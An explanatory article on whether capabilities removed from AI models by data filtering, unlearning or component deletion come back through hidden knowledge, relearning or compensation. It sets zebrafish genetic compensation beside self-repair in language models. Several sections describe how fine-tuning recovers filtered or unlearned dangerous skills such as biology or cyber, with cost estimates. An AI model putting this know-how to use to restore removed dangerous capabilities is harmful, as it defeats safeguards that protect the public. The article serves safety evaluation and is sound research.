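# Whether capabilities removed in training are rebuilt by other routes

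## What removing a capability means and how it can return

Capability removal is the attempt to leave an AI model unable to do one particular thing, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, while it stays good at everything else. Developers filter documents out of the training data, train a finished model further until it loses the targeted knowledge, or delete or suppress parts of the network. "Removal" covers any intervention with this aim, even if it fails.

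A developer who says that a model lacks a dangerous capability is usually reporting a test result from before release. People who rely on the claim need to know whether the capability will stay absent after release. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained network. Nobody can recall it, and anyone who downloads it can train it further. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes justified open release by pointing to the data they left out of pretraining.

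A capability can also come back without anyone trying to restore it. While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities (Anthropic, quoted in ITPro). For Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, the company deliberately avoided training on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model still improved substantially on those tasks because it had become more capable in general. It found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in the company's test, according to Quartz (2026), against 80% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model in this field. It was much weaker at turning them into working attacks, with 4 successes to Mythos 5's 13. In September the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched or exceeded the newer Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's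 *System Card* (2026). Either more general progress or a change in what the company trained on could explain that result.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text.

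The adjustable numbers in the network are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of text:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

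This rule does not specify which part of the network should do which job. A token excluded from the loss contributes no gradient of its own.

The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a running set of numbers for every token, adds to it and passes the sum on, so later layers work with what earlier ones added. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel, each moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers often use ablation, which means switching off or overwriting a head or other component to see what changes.

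Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a broad corpus. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights on a smaller, chosen set of material. Some later stages reward whole answers or finished tasks instead of scoring single tokens, but they still update the weights using a gradient. The weights stay fixed when people use the finished model, though the model can use anything in its prompt.

### Where a removal can act

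A developer can intervene on the data, on the training signal, on the components while training is under way, or on the finished weights.

Data filtering leaves chosen documents or tokens out of training so that the model does not learn a capability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. They used a classifier to mark individual medical tokens. In some models they replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder, so the network never read them. In others they used loss masking, which kept the tokens as context but gave the network no gradient for predicting them. They warn that a model may still form useful internal representations of tokens it only reads as context. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*,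 used a similar method to withhold the training signal for single skills. A never-supervised model is one that has gone through all its training without the signal for a skill, as opposed to one that learned the skill and lost it.

Developers can also remove a capability by training it into a part of the model that they can delete before release. In gradient routing, they do this by controlling which weights each kind of data may update, so that the capability develops in that part. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, mention that this has an advantage over filtering because the developer can end up with two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it.

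Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains or edits it until it loses chosen knowledge. The forget set is the material the model should do badly on afterwards, and the retain set is the material it should still do well on. One common method, among those that Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, examined, runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. It minimizes

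− (loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where α sets how much the developer cares about collateral damage. Another method, representation misdirection (RMU), scrambles the network's internal activity on forget-set text and holds it steady elsewhere.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling all of this unlearning. They would reserve the word for a procedure whose result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Few methods aimed at dangerous knowledge attempt that, and the looser usage has persisted. The retrained model is still the right comparison for determining what a removal left behind.

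### Four kinds of return

Sometimes removal changes only what the model outputs, and the knowledge stays in the weights. Deeb and Roger illustrate the difference between hiding a fact and removing it with the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, a model that had really lost the fact should end up with weights that do not predictably differ from its current ones. If the weights would predictably differ, the information is still in them. Hidden knowledge can resurface when a user rewords the question or asks in another language. Deeb and Roger also recovered hidden facts by fine-tuning the model on unrelated facts.

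In other cases, existing components take over the work of the one that was removed. This happens on a small scale in language models. When a researcher ablates one attention head, later components partly restore the output without further training, an effect known as self-repair. Genetic compensation in biology is similar: other genes change their activity and make up for a mutated one.

Further training can rebuild a removed capability, which is called relearning. Someone may do this on purpose by fine-tuning on the missing material, or it may happen as a by-product when a developer deletes a component and continues ordinary training.

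The capability can also come from a source that the removal did not touch. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose English training documents contained occasional scraps of French, which were enough for users to get basic French out of it. A prompt can also supply what a filter took out, as when a user pastes in a manual.

A compensatory route is any component, body of data or strategy that supplies a function after its usual source is gone. Compensation in the strict sense also requires a change caused by the removal. Hidden knowledge does not count, because only the output changed. Leftover data does not count either, since GPT-2's scraps of French would have been in the corpus even if no one had filtered out the French documents. Two heads that always did the same job in parallel are redundant, but a later head that changes its output when an earlier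 one is disabled does compensate. Continued training after a deletion also qualifies, because the deletion raises the loss and training restores the function to reduce it. Fine-tuning on the removed textbook does not qualify, because it teaches the material directly.

An examiner can look for hidden knowledge, redundant parts and leftover data as soon as a capability is removed. Compensation through further training appears only after that training, so a test on the day of the removal will miss it.

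### Means and demand

A removal can take away the means of a capability, which is the component that carries it out, or the demand for it, which is the training signal that rewards it. Consider a model that closes brackets correctly, and suppose that one attention head does most of the work. Its total loss splits into two parts:

total loss = loss on closing brackets + loss on everything else

Suppose a developer deletes the bracket-closing head and resumes training on the same text. The bracket loss jumps, and its gradient pushes the remaining weights towards any arrangement that gets brackets right again. The update rule doesn't favour the old arrangement over a new one. Suppose instead that the developer trains without the bracket loss from the start and deletes nothing. Bracket errors then add nothing to the loss, so they produce no gradient and there is no direct pressure to build a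 bracket-closing head.

This suggests the hypothesis that gradient descent tends to rebuild a lost mechanism for as long as training requires the capability it supported, and tends not to build a capability that training doesn't require. Either half could be wrong. A damaged network may have too little spare capacity or training left to rebuild anything. A component may also matter so much early in training that, without it, the network settles into a different solution and never returns to the old one.

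The half about demand looks less certain, because demand is hard to remove completely. In the bracket example, "everything else" may include text that is easier to predict for a model that keeps track of brackets, in which case the remaining loss still rewards part of the skill. Claude Opus 5 may be an example, since Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model whose cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training". Finding a flaw in a program is part of ordinary debugging, but writing an attack that exploits it mostly is not, which would explain why the model was so much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. That explanation is a guess, but the hypothesis predicts this sort of pattern.

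The timing of removal also matters. If a developer withdraws the training signal for a skill only after the model has learned it, nothing pushes the network to either rebuild or dismantle the mechanisms behind it. Unlearning has a related weakness. It penalizes the capability for a limited number of steps, and once the penalty stops, any later training on relevant text again pushes the model toward the capability, while most of the mechanisms may still be in place.

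### Why a low score settles little

A model that scores 25% on an exam with four options per question is doing no better than guessing. It may have lost the knowledge, but it may also have kept all of it and learned to answer badly, or be missing only one piece. A lower score is no better evidence that the knowledge is gone. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question can score close to zero, while one retrained without the forget set would still get some answers partly right from what it learned elsewhere.

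Rathi and Radford found that a model's initial score can mislead about how easily it regains a capability. They compared models that had never trained on the filtered medical text with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone RMU. The unlearned model started out substantially worse at predicting medical text. But at the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model to match an unfiltered model. Some developers already test how capable their models can become with fine-tuning. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and used the result to judge the risk of release.

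### Relearning cost and its baseline

The amount of training needed to bring a capability back is more informative than the score, provided there is something to compare it with. Deeb and Roger note that in earlier unlearning studies, the number of fine-tuning steps before a fact returns is not enough to tell whether the fact was hidden or the model learned it afresh. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) applied one fine-tuning procedure both to facts a model had learned before and to 192 facts it had never seen. The new facts took a median of just under four steps, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of a step, or 18%. Without the comparison to new facts, a return in three steps could be mistaken for evidence that a fact had barely been hidden.

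The usual baseline for a whole skill is a newly initialized network, one of the same design whose weights are still random:

relearning cost = training needed to reach a set level after the removal ÷ training a new network needs to reach the same level

Suppose two models, A and B, both score 25% on the four-option exam. A new network of the same design needs 10 billion training tokens to reach 70%. Model A needs 100 million, or 1% as many, and model B needs 6 billion, or 60% as many. Their equal exam scores don't reveal that model A already has nearly everything it needs, while model B still has most of the learning to do.

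The figure of 1% does not establish that model A still had the skill in hidden form, because a network with broad training learns a new subject faster than an untrained one. Marosi and Antal found that never-supervised models acquired a withheld skill with a small fraction of the data that a new network needed. Measuring the effect of the removal therefore requires a model C, which had the same general training as A but never the material in question. If C also needs 1%, the removal left A no closer to the skill than if it had never learned it. If C needs 20%, the removal left A with a twentyfold head start over C.

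The comparison is fair only if every model gets the best training available to it. Deeb and Roger note that some methods specifically make fine-tuning slower or harder, which would make a capability look harder to recover even if no knowledge had been removed. Rathi and Radford therefore chose the step size that let each model match the unfiltered one soonest, as a determined attacker would.

Relearning costs given as percentages should also be given in dollars. If training a network from scratch to a given level of capability costs 1,000 dollars, a relearning cost of 60% is 600 dollars, which many people can afford. If it costs 100 million dollars, even 1% is a million. Specialized models in biology tend to be small and cheap to train, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter on their largest protein model costs about 80 dollars of processor time.

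## Zebrafish that compensate for a deleted gene

Biologists study what a gene does by disabling it and looking for defects, but quite often they find none. The best-studied case is *egfl7*, a blood-vessel gene in the zebrafish, a small freshwater fish. When researchers temporarily block the gene's product, most embryos fail to develop normal circulation, but fish with a permanent mutation that disables the same gene usually grow up healthy.

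A cell copies a gene from DNA into messenger RNA, then reads the messenger RNA three letters at a time to build a protein. A knockout is a permanent mutation that disables the gene. A knockdown leaves the gene intact and temporarily reduces its RNA or protein. The usual knockdown tool in zebrafish is a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that binds to a specific messenger RNA. The morpholino against *egfl7* keeps the cell from translating the gene's messenger RNA into protein.

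By 2015, zebrafish researchers had many cases in which knocking a gene out did less damage than knocking it down, though it should do at least as much. Salanga and Salanga (2021), in *Genotype to Phenotype*, describe a study by Kok and colleagues, who made more than twenty mutant lines for blood-vessel genes. Ten lines lacked the defects expected from earlier work, and only three had defects like those seen after knockdown. Kok's group suspected that the morpholinos used for knockdown often cause damage by acting on something other than their target. If that were the whole explanation, many of these genes would never have been essential, and the mutants would have had nothing to compensate for.

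### Knockout and knockdown of *egfl7*

In 2015 Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues tested that explanation on *egfl7* in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*. Their mutation shortened the gene by four letters, which shifted the three-letter reading frame and created an early stop signal. The mutant gene could code for a protein of only 77 amino acids, instead of the normal 277. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had bleeding in the brain three days after fertilization. The mutants otherwise had normal-looking blood vessels and survived to become fertile adults. Among normal embryos injected with one nanogram of morpholino, 69% had no circulation after two days.

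Several controls suggest that toxicity alone does not explain the vessel defects. The one-nanogram dose cut the amount of Egfl7 protein by about 80% without significantly raising the activity of *p53*, a gene that morpholinos often switch on when they cause unintended damage, although two and four nanograms did raise it. The group also used CRISPR interference, which blocks the copying of the gene into RNA. This method lowered *egfl7* messenger RNA by about 60% and caused the same kinds of vessel defect. Because the two reagents are so different, they are unlikely to share a side effect.

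In the most telling control, Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino into the mutants. A toxic reagent should harm mutants as much as other embryos, while one that acts only through *egfl7* should not affect fish that already lack working Egfl7. The researchers bred parents with one normal and one mutant copy of the gene, so about a quarter of the offspring should have inherited two mutant copies. They injected the embryos, picked out 32 with vessel defects and only then checked their genes. If the mutation made no difference, about eight of the 32 should have had two mutant copies and about eight should have had two normal ones. Instead, three had two mutant copies and 17 had two normal ones. At half the dose, only one of 42 damaged embryos had two mutant copies, compared with eight of the ten that looked normal.

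Morpholino toxicity may still contribute to the defects in some experiments. The *phenotype summary* in ZFIN, the zebrafish research database, lists a 2019 study by Lai and colleagues in which the *egfl7* morpholino raised the expression of *p53* and several stress and immune genes in embryos without the mutation. Such effects could make defects in knockdown embryos worse than those caused by losing Egfl7 alone, but they do not explain why the mutants were largely unaffected.

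To find out what protected the mutants, Rossi and colleagues measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Emilins share an important functional segment with Egfl7 and, like it, can regulate the formation of elastic tissue. Three emilin genes were more active in the mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown.

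The group then tested whether Emilins could compensate for the loss of Egfl7. They injected embryos with the morpholino together with messenger RNA for Emilin2 or Emilin3. The share of embryos without circulation fell from 69% to 37% with Emilin2 and 35% with Emilin3, compared with 19% with messenger RNA for Egfl7 itself. Emilins therefore seem to replace part of what Egfl7 does, and the group expected other genes to help too.

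### From a premature stop to a more active relative

The loss of Egfl7's function did not look like the trigger, since both knockdowns removed much of the product and left the emilin genes unchanged. Damage to the DNA was not enough either. A different mutation, which removed three letters and cost the protein a single amino acid, did not raise the emilin genes. That left the faulty messenger RNA. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied it in six zebrafish genes, including *egfl7*, and four mouse genes. They proposed roughly this sequence:

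1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in the messenger RNA. Biologists call this a premature stop codon.
2. The cell's quality control detects the early stop during translation and breaks the RNA down, a process known as nonsense-mediated decay.
3. Proteins involved in the decay enter the nucleus, possibly guided by fragments of the RNA, and reach genes with a similar sequence.
4. Those genes become more active. If one of them codes for a protein that can do the missing protein's job, the animal may develop normally.

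Transcriptional adaptation is a change in RNA levels caused by a mutation itself rather than by the loss of the gene's function. It counts as genetic compensation only if it also makes up for that loss.

El-Brolosy and colleagues tested this sequence at different points. Injecting normal messenger RNA into four of the zebrafish mutants, including *egfl7*, restored the missing function, but the related genes stayed just as active. Two mutants with a premature stop but little or no RNA decay showed no response. Disabling *upf1*, a gene that nonsense-mediated decay depends on, reduced the decay and abolished the response in three other mutants. The group also produced the response in normal embryos by injecting RNA without the cap that protects it from rapid breakdown. When they added a sequence that made the uncapped RNA resistant to decay, the activity of the related genes no longer rose.

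They then made mutants that produce no messenger RNA from the gene, by deleting either the whole gene or its promoter, the region where copying starts. These mutants lose at least as much of the gene's function as mutants with a premature stop, so they should compensate just as well if lost function is the trigger. When they did this to three zebrafish genes, related genes did not become more active. The decay of faulty messenger RNA can therefore trigger compensation where the absence of the protein does not. Fish with the whole of *egfl7* deleted had pronounced vessel defects and a weaker rise in the emilin genes, but some rise remained, so something other than decay probably contributes there. For anyone trying to remove a function, deleting the whole gene worked where a four-letter mutation had failed.

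The response is also selective. In three kinds of mouse knockout cells, at least half of the genes whose sequence resembled the mutated gene's RNA became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes.

A group in China had found a similar case in the liver. Zhejiang University's *Hope for treating genetic disorders via genetic compensation response* (2019) reports that zebrafish had small livers after a knockdown of the gene *capn3a* but not after a knockout. According to Salanga and Salanga, ten related genes were more active in the mutants. Another gene, *wdr5*, helps to place activating chemical marks near the start of genes. Knocking it down lowered the activity of two of the ten and brought back the small liver, which is strong evidence that the mutants needed the compensation.

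The Zhejiang group disagreed about the trigger. In their model, a protein called Upf3a binds to the faulty RNA while it is still intact and helps activate the related genes, while the decay is a separate process. *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response induced by leg1* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) supported this model with the finding that compensation for another zebrafish gene, *leg1*, needed Upf3a but not the decay factor Upf1.

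Later experiments in mouse cells support the decay explanation. In *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025) used an enzyme to cut the messenger RNA of *Actg1*, a gene for the structural protein actin, in cells where the gene was not mutated. After 14 hours, the amount of that RNA had fallen and a related gene, *Actg2*, had become more active. The cells had no premature stop for Upf3a to act on, and the level of the protein showed no obvious change. Both mechanisms may still exist, in different genes.

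Decay would also explain why the *egfl7* knockdowns did not raise expression of the emilin genes. The morpholino blocks translation of the mRNA, and CRISPR interference stops the cell from completing it, so neither should produce many RNA fragments. Results from small interfering RNAs, another common knockdown tool, are harder to explain this way. These can work by degrading their target, yet *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) lists several genes for which they caused defects that the knockouts lacked. Perhaps only some ways of breaking up RNA leave fragments that trigger compensation.

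Until this year it was unclear how debris from decayed mRNA outside the nucleus could affect genes inside it. In *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026) used mouse cells with an RNA-destabilizing mutation in *Actg1*. They knocked out genes across the genome to see which ones the rise in *Actg2* depended on. They found ILF3, a protein that binds RNA and moves in and out of the nucleus. Without ILF3, *Actg2* became less active but the cells still destroyed the faulty RNA, so ILF3 must act after the decay.

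The same group narrowed the trigger to a stretch of 75 letters in the *Actg1* message. Putting that piece of RNA into normal cells raised *Actg2* expression, as long as the cells had ILF3. Part of the piece matches *Actg2* exactly, and changing a few letters there eliminated the effect. In their working model, ILF3 binds to fragments of the destroyed message, and the fragments pair with RNA made at a gene of similar sequence. This brings ILF3 to that gene, where it recruits other proteins that increase the gene's activity. The group has not yet established what size and structure a fragment must have.

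### Redundancy and feedback

A knockout can also look healthy because two genes already did the same job. A gene may also be able to replace another without the animal using it that way. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* gives the example of two muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Extra *smyd1a* rescued the muscles of fish that lacked *smyd1b*, but the fish did not increase *smyd1a* activity on their own. The review classifies this as redundancy, not compensation.

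In the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, the genes *act-5* and *act-3* mainly work in different tissues. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that a premature stop codon in *act-5* switched on the control region of *act-3* in the intestine, where *act-5* normally works. Existing overlap between the genes cannot easily explain this, because *act-3* had mostly been active elsewhere.

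In other cases, the loss of function itself triggers compensation. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice without *Rpl22*, a gene for part of the cell's protein-making machinery. The RPL22 protein normally limits the activity of a closely related gene, *Rpl22l1*. Without RPL22, *Rpl22l1* becomes more active and protein production continues normally. A knockdown helps to identify such feedback because it removes the protein without mutating the gene. In human cells, *RBL1* expression rose after both a mutation and a knockdown of its relative *RBL2*, which suggests feedback. Expression of the emilin genes rose only in the mutant zebrafish.

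Some compensation fits neither pattern. RNA decay cannot explain one case, which *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* traces to a stretch of regulatory DNA that already contacted the related gene, Mesp1, during development and began to activate it after Mesp2 was lost.

### How often mutants compensate

According to Xie, Ma and colleagues, about 80% of gene-edited zebrafish mutants have no obvious defects. This figure includes fish whose mutated gene has a redundant partner or isn't needed, so it doesn't measure how common compensation is. In *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026) looked for transcriptional adaptation in 282 wild yeast strains. The strains carried 2,863 mutations that cut a protein short, each in only one of a gene's two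 copies. They had less RNA from the faulty copies, as expected from decay, but showed no clear sign of adaptation. Marszałek and colleagues add that only some of the mutants tested in other species compensate.

The response does not always help, either. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* found that in one family of worm genes, a premature stop codon could either increase or decrease the activity of related genes, depending on the mutation.

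Age also matters. Salanga and Salanga describe zebrafish with a mutation in *nid1a* that were too short for their first three days and then gradually reached normal length, with help from two related genes. In *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay*, the effect appeared in human nerve cells early in their development but not in more mature cells or in the adult zebrafish brain. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, genetic background is another source of variation, and off-target or toxic effects of morpholinos often account for differences between knockouts and knockdowns.

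A healthy mutant with a more active related gene is therefore only a candidate for compensation. Disabling the suspected substitute in the mutant gives better evidence. Salanga and Salanga report such a test for *bag3*, a gene whose knockdown damages the heart and muscles. The mutants looked normal, and a related gene, *bag2*, was more active in them. The defects appeared when researchers blocked *bag2* in the mutants, and also when they knocked down *upf1* to prevent the mRNA decay. The test used a morpholino against *bag2*, so it needs the same toxicity checks as the original knockdown.

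### What the case predicts for a neural network

The *egfl7* experiments are weaker evidence than they seem that, by analogy, a network that develops without a component should suffer less than a finished network that suddenly loses it. Deleting the whole gene was as early and as permanent as the four-letter mutation, but it did serious harm. Fragments of the mutated gene's RNA protected the fish with the smaller mutation.

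The evidence that timing matters is stronger in mice. El-Brolosy and Stainier list several genes whose loss does more damage when researchers delete them in particular cells than when the whole animal develops without them. One is *Rb1*, which helps keep resting cells from dividing. Resting cells can start dividing again when they lose the gene, but those from mice that never had it do not, at least partly because they contain more of a related protein, p107. Interactions between tissues could explain some of the other cases, since deleting a gene in one tissue leaves the rest of the body normal.

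The zebrafish results also suggest that compensation needs a trigger and a related part that can take over. If a network still needs the lost capability to keep its training loss low, as in the earlier bracket example, the rise in loss is the trigger, and the related part is any component that gradient descent can adapt to replace what was lost. Recovery should then be fastest where the network already has components that do something similar.

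The comparison fails because the triggers differ. A network has no counterpart to RNA decay, because a deleted attention head leaves no fragments that make similar heads more active. Training responds to lost function, which El-Brolosy and colleagues ruled out as the main trigger in their mutants. The feedback between *Rpl22* and its relative is a closer parallel.

In the fish, deleting the entire gene removed the RNA and with it most of the response. By contrast, in a network whose training still rewards the capability, deleting more of the mechanism would tend to raise the loss further and increase the pressure to rebuild the capability, although less of the old mechanism would remain to build on.

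Gradient descent can also build a mechanism that did not exist before, whereas a fish can only change the activity of genes it already has. Training keeps adjusting the substitute as long as this lowers the loss, but the decay response in fish does not depend on whether circulation improves. So knockouts that fail to compensate are weak evidence that a network would also fail.

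## Language models that partly recover when a component is switched off

Self-repair in a language model happens within a single run of the network, unlike the compensation in zebrafish. When a researcher switches off one component, later components receive different input, so their output changes in a way that partly makes up for the loss.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first known case involved a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, does this.

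Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Some heads detect that John occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from John. Three name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, and they can do this with almost any name. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover reading a single name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

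Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name to give but kept the information about grammar. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the right name, and the group called the eight strongest of them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the other four had split their attention between the two names or favoured John.

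The group suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so the network benefits from having backup components.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested its recall of facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), on 1,209 prompts. They used resample ablation on one whole layer at a time, replacing the layer's output with what it had produced on other prompts.

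When researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18 of a language model, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

They also saw a different response in the MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer that process every token separately. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it by less after the group ablated an attention layer that supported that answer. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit by less, so most of the recovery there involved no substitute for the ablated layer.

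Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it. It is unclear why models would learn self-repair, because nobody removes layers from a model in ordinary use, and spare capacity for that event looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest, while stressing that this is conjecture, that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would favour networks that can compensate.

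### Measuring self-repair

Every component adds its output to the running sum that the model finally converts into logits. A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to a logit in this way, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates it and lets all later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

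self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits directly to the right answer. Ablation reduces this contribution to zero, but the answer's logit falls by only 0.8. Self-repair is then −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2 logits, or 60% of what the head contributed. If the logit had fallen by 2.5 instead, self-repair would be −0.5, meaning later components did worse without the head.

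This measure covers only a head's direct contribution to the answer. A head that mainly supplies information to other heads has little direct effect to restore. Two basic types of such heads, including one that tracks the previous token, did not seem to Rushing and Nanda to be repaired at all. The self-repair figures could therefore greatly understate how fragile a capability is when it depends on a long chain of heads.

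Earlier work had used narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda ran models on ordinary text from a pretraining corpus and ablated one head at a time. They found self-repair when they ablated many of the later heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was incomplete on average, but for the same head it varied from token to token. It ranged from very little to more than the head's original contribution, so the model sometimes did better without the head.

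### Repair without a substitute

Part of this recovery is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final running sum by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest of the sum makes the sum smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, and no later component responds, then

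change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss, although no other component behaves differently.

Rushing and Nanda isolated LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no head or MLP comes after the ablated head. The output still recovered, and only LayerNorm could have caused that. They estimate that LayerNorm accounts for around 30% of self-repair across many layers, but they consider this figure rough because self-repair is so noisy.

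Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker subtraction by late MLPs, which they call anti-erasure, to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to an answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Without the head, the neuron no longer makes its subtraction, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the formula gives 1.4 logits of self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

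Some attention heads work in the same way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. On the IOI task, it lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct name. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so this head suppresses it less. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the task. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads use a different mechanism.

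Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis to explain the backup heads. Under this hypothesis, each layer receives a draft of the answer and makes changes that tend to improve it. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If researchers ablate that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began copying names. They also found that some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input. They consider the hypothesis speculative because some jobs seem to depend on heads that have no backup.

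### The dose study

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is more regular than it looks. They proposed that ablation mostly releases opposition that was already present, and that no dormant backup switches on. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only compares the model with and without the component. A backup that switches on at some threshold and a component that responds in proportion to the loss can look the same in that comparison, so they varied the strength of the disturbance.

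The researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal that decided the verdict. The researchers called these neurons the core and varied their activity along a scale, λ. At λ = +1, the core has its normal activity for the statement. At λ = −1, it has the activity it would have for the partner statement. At λ = 0, it is halfway between the two, so it carries no information about which statement is true.

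On this scale, setting a neuron to zero may not be neutral. If its activity is 5 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, the halfway point is 3. Zero then corresponds to λ = −1.5, so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. The size of this push also varies between pairs of statements. Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation studies have been changing activity by a different, uncontrolled amount for each prompt, which would make even a regular response look noisy.

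They then measured how much a later component supports the right verdict at each dose, which they call E. To do this, they swapped the component's activity for the value it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a positive γ passes on the core's signal, and the group calls it a relay. One with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it opposes the verdict more strongly as the core's signal grows.

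One neuron in the Qwen model had an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. In the intact model, E is −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95, so the neuron works against the right verdict by almost 3 logits. With the core at neutral, E is −1.79. In an ordinary ablation study, this rise of about 1.2 logits would count as repair, even though the neuron still works against the right verdict.

The group tested 81 components, mostly single neurons, and 68 of them had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other components, because the group chose ones that promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. γ also tended to be larger for components that the weights connect more closely to the core, which supports the idea that the response is built into the network before any ablation.

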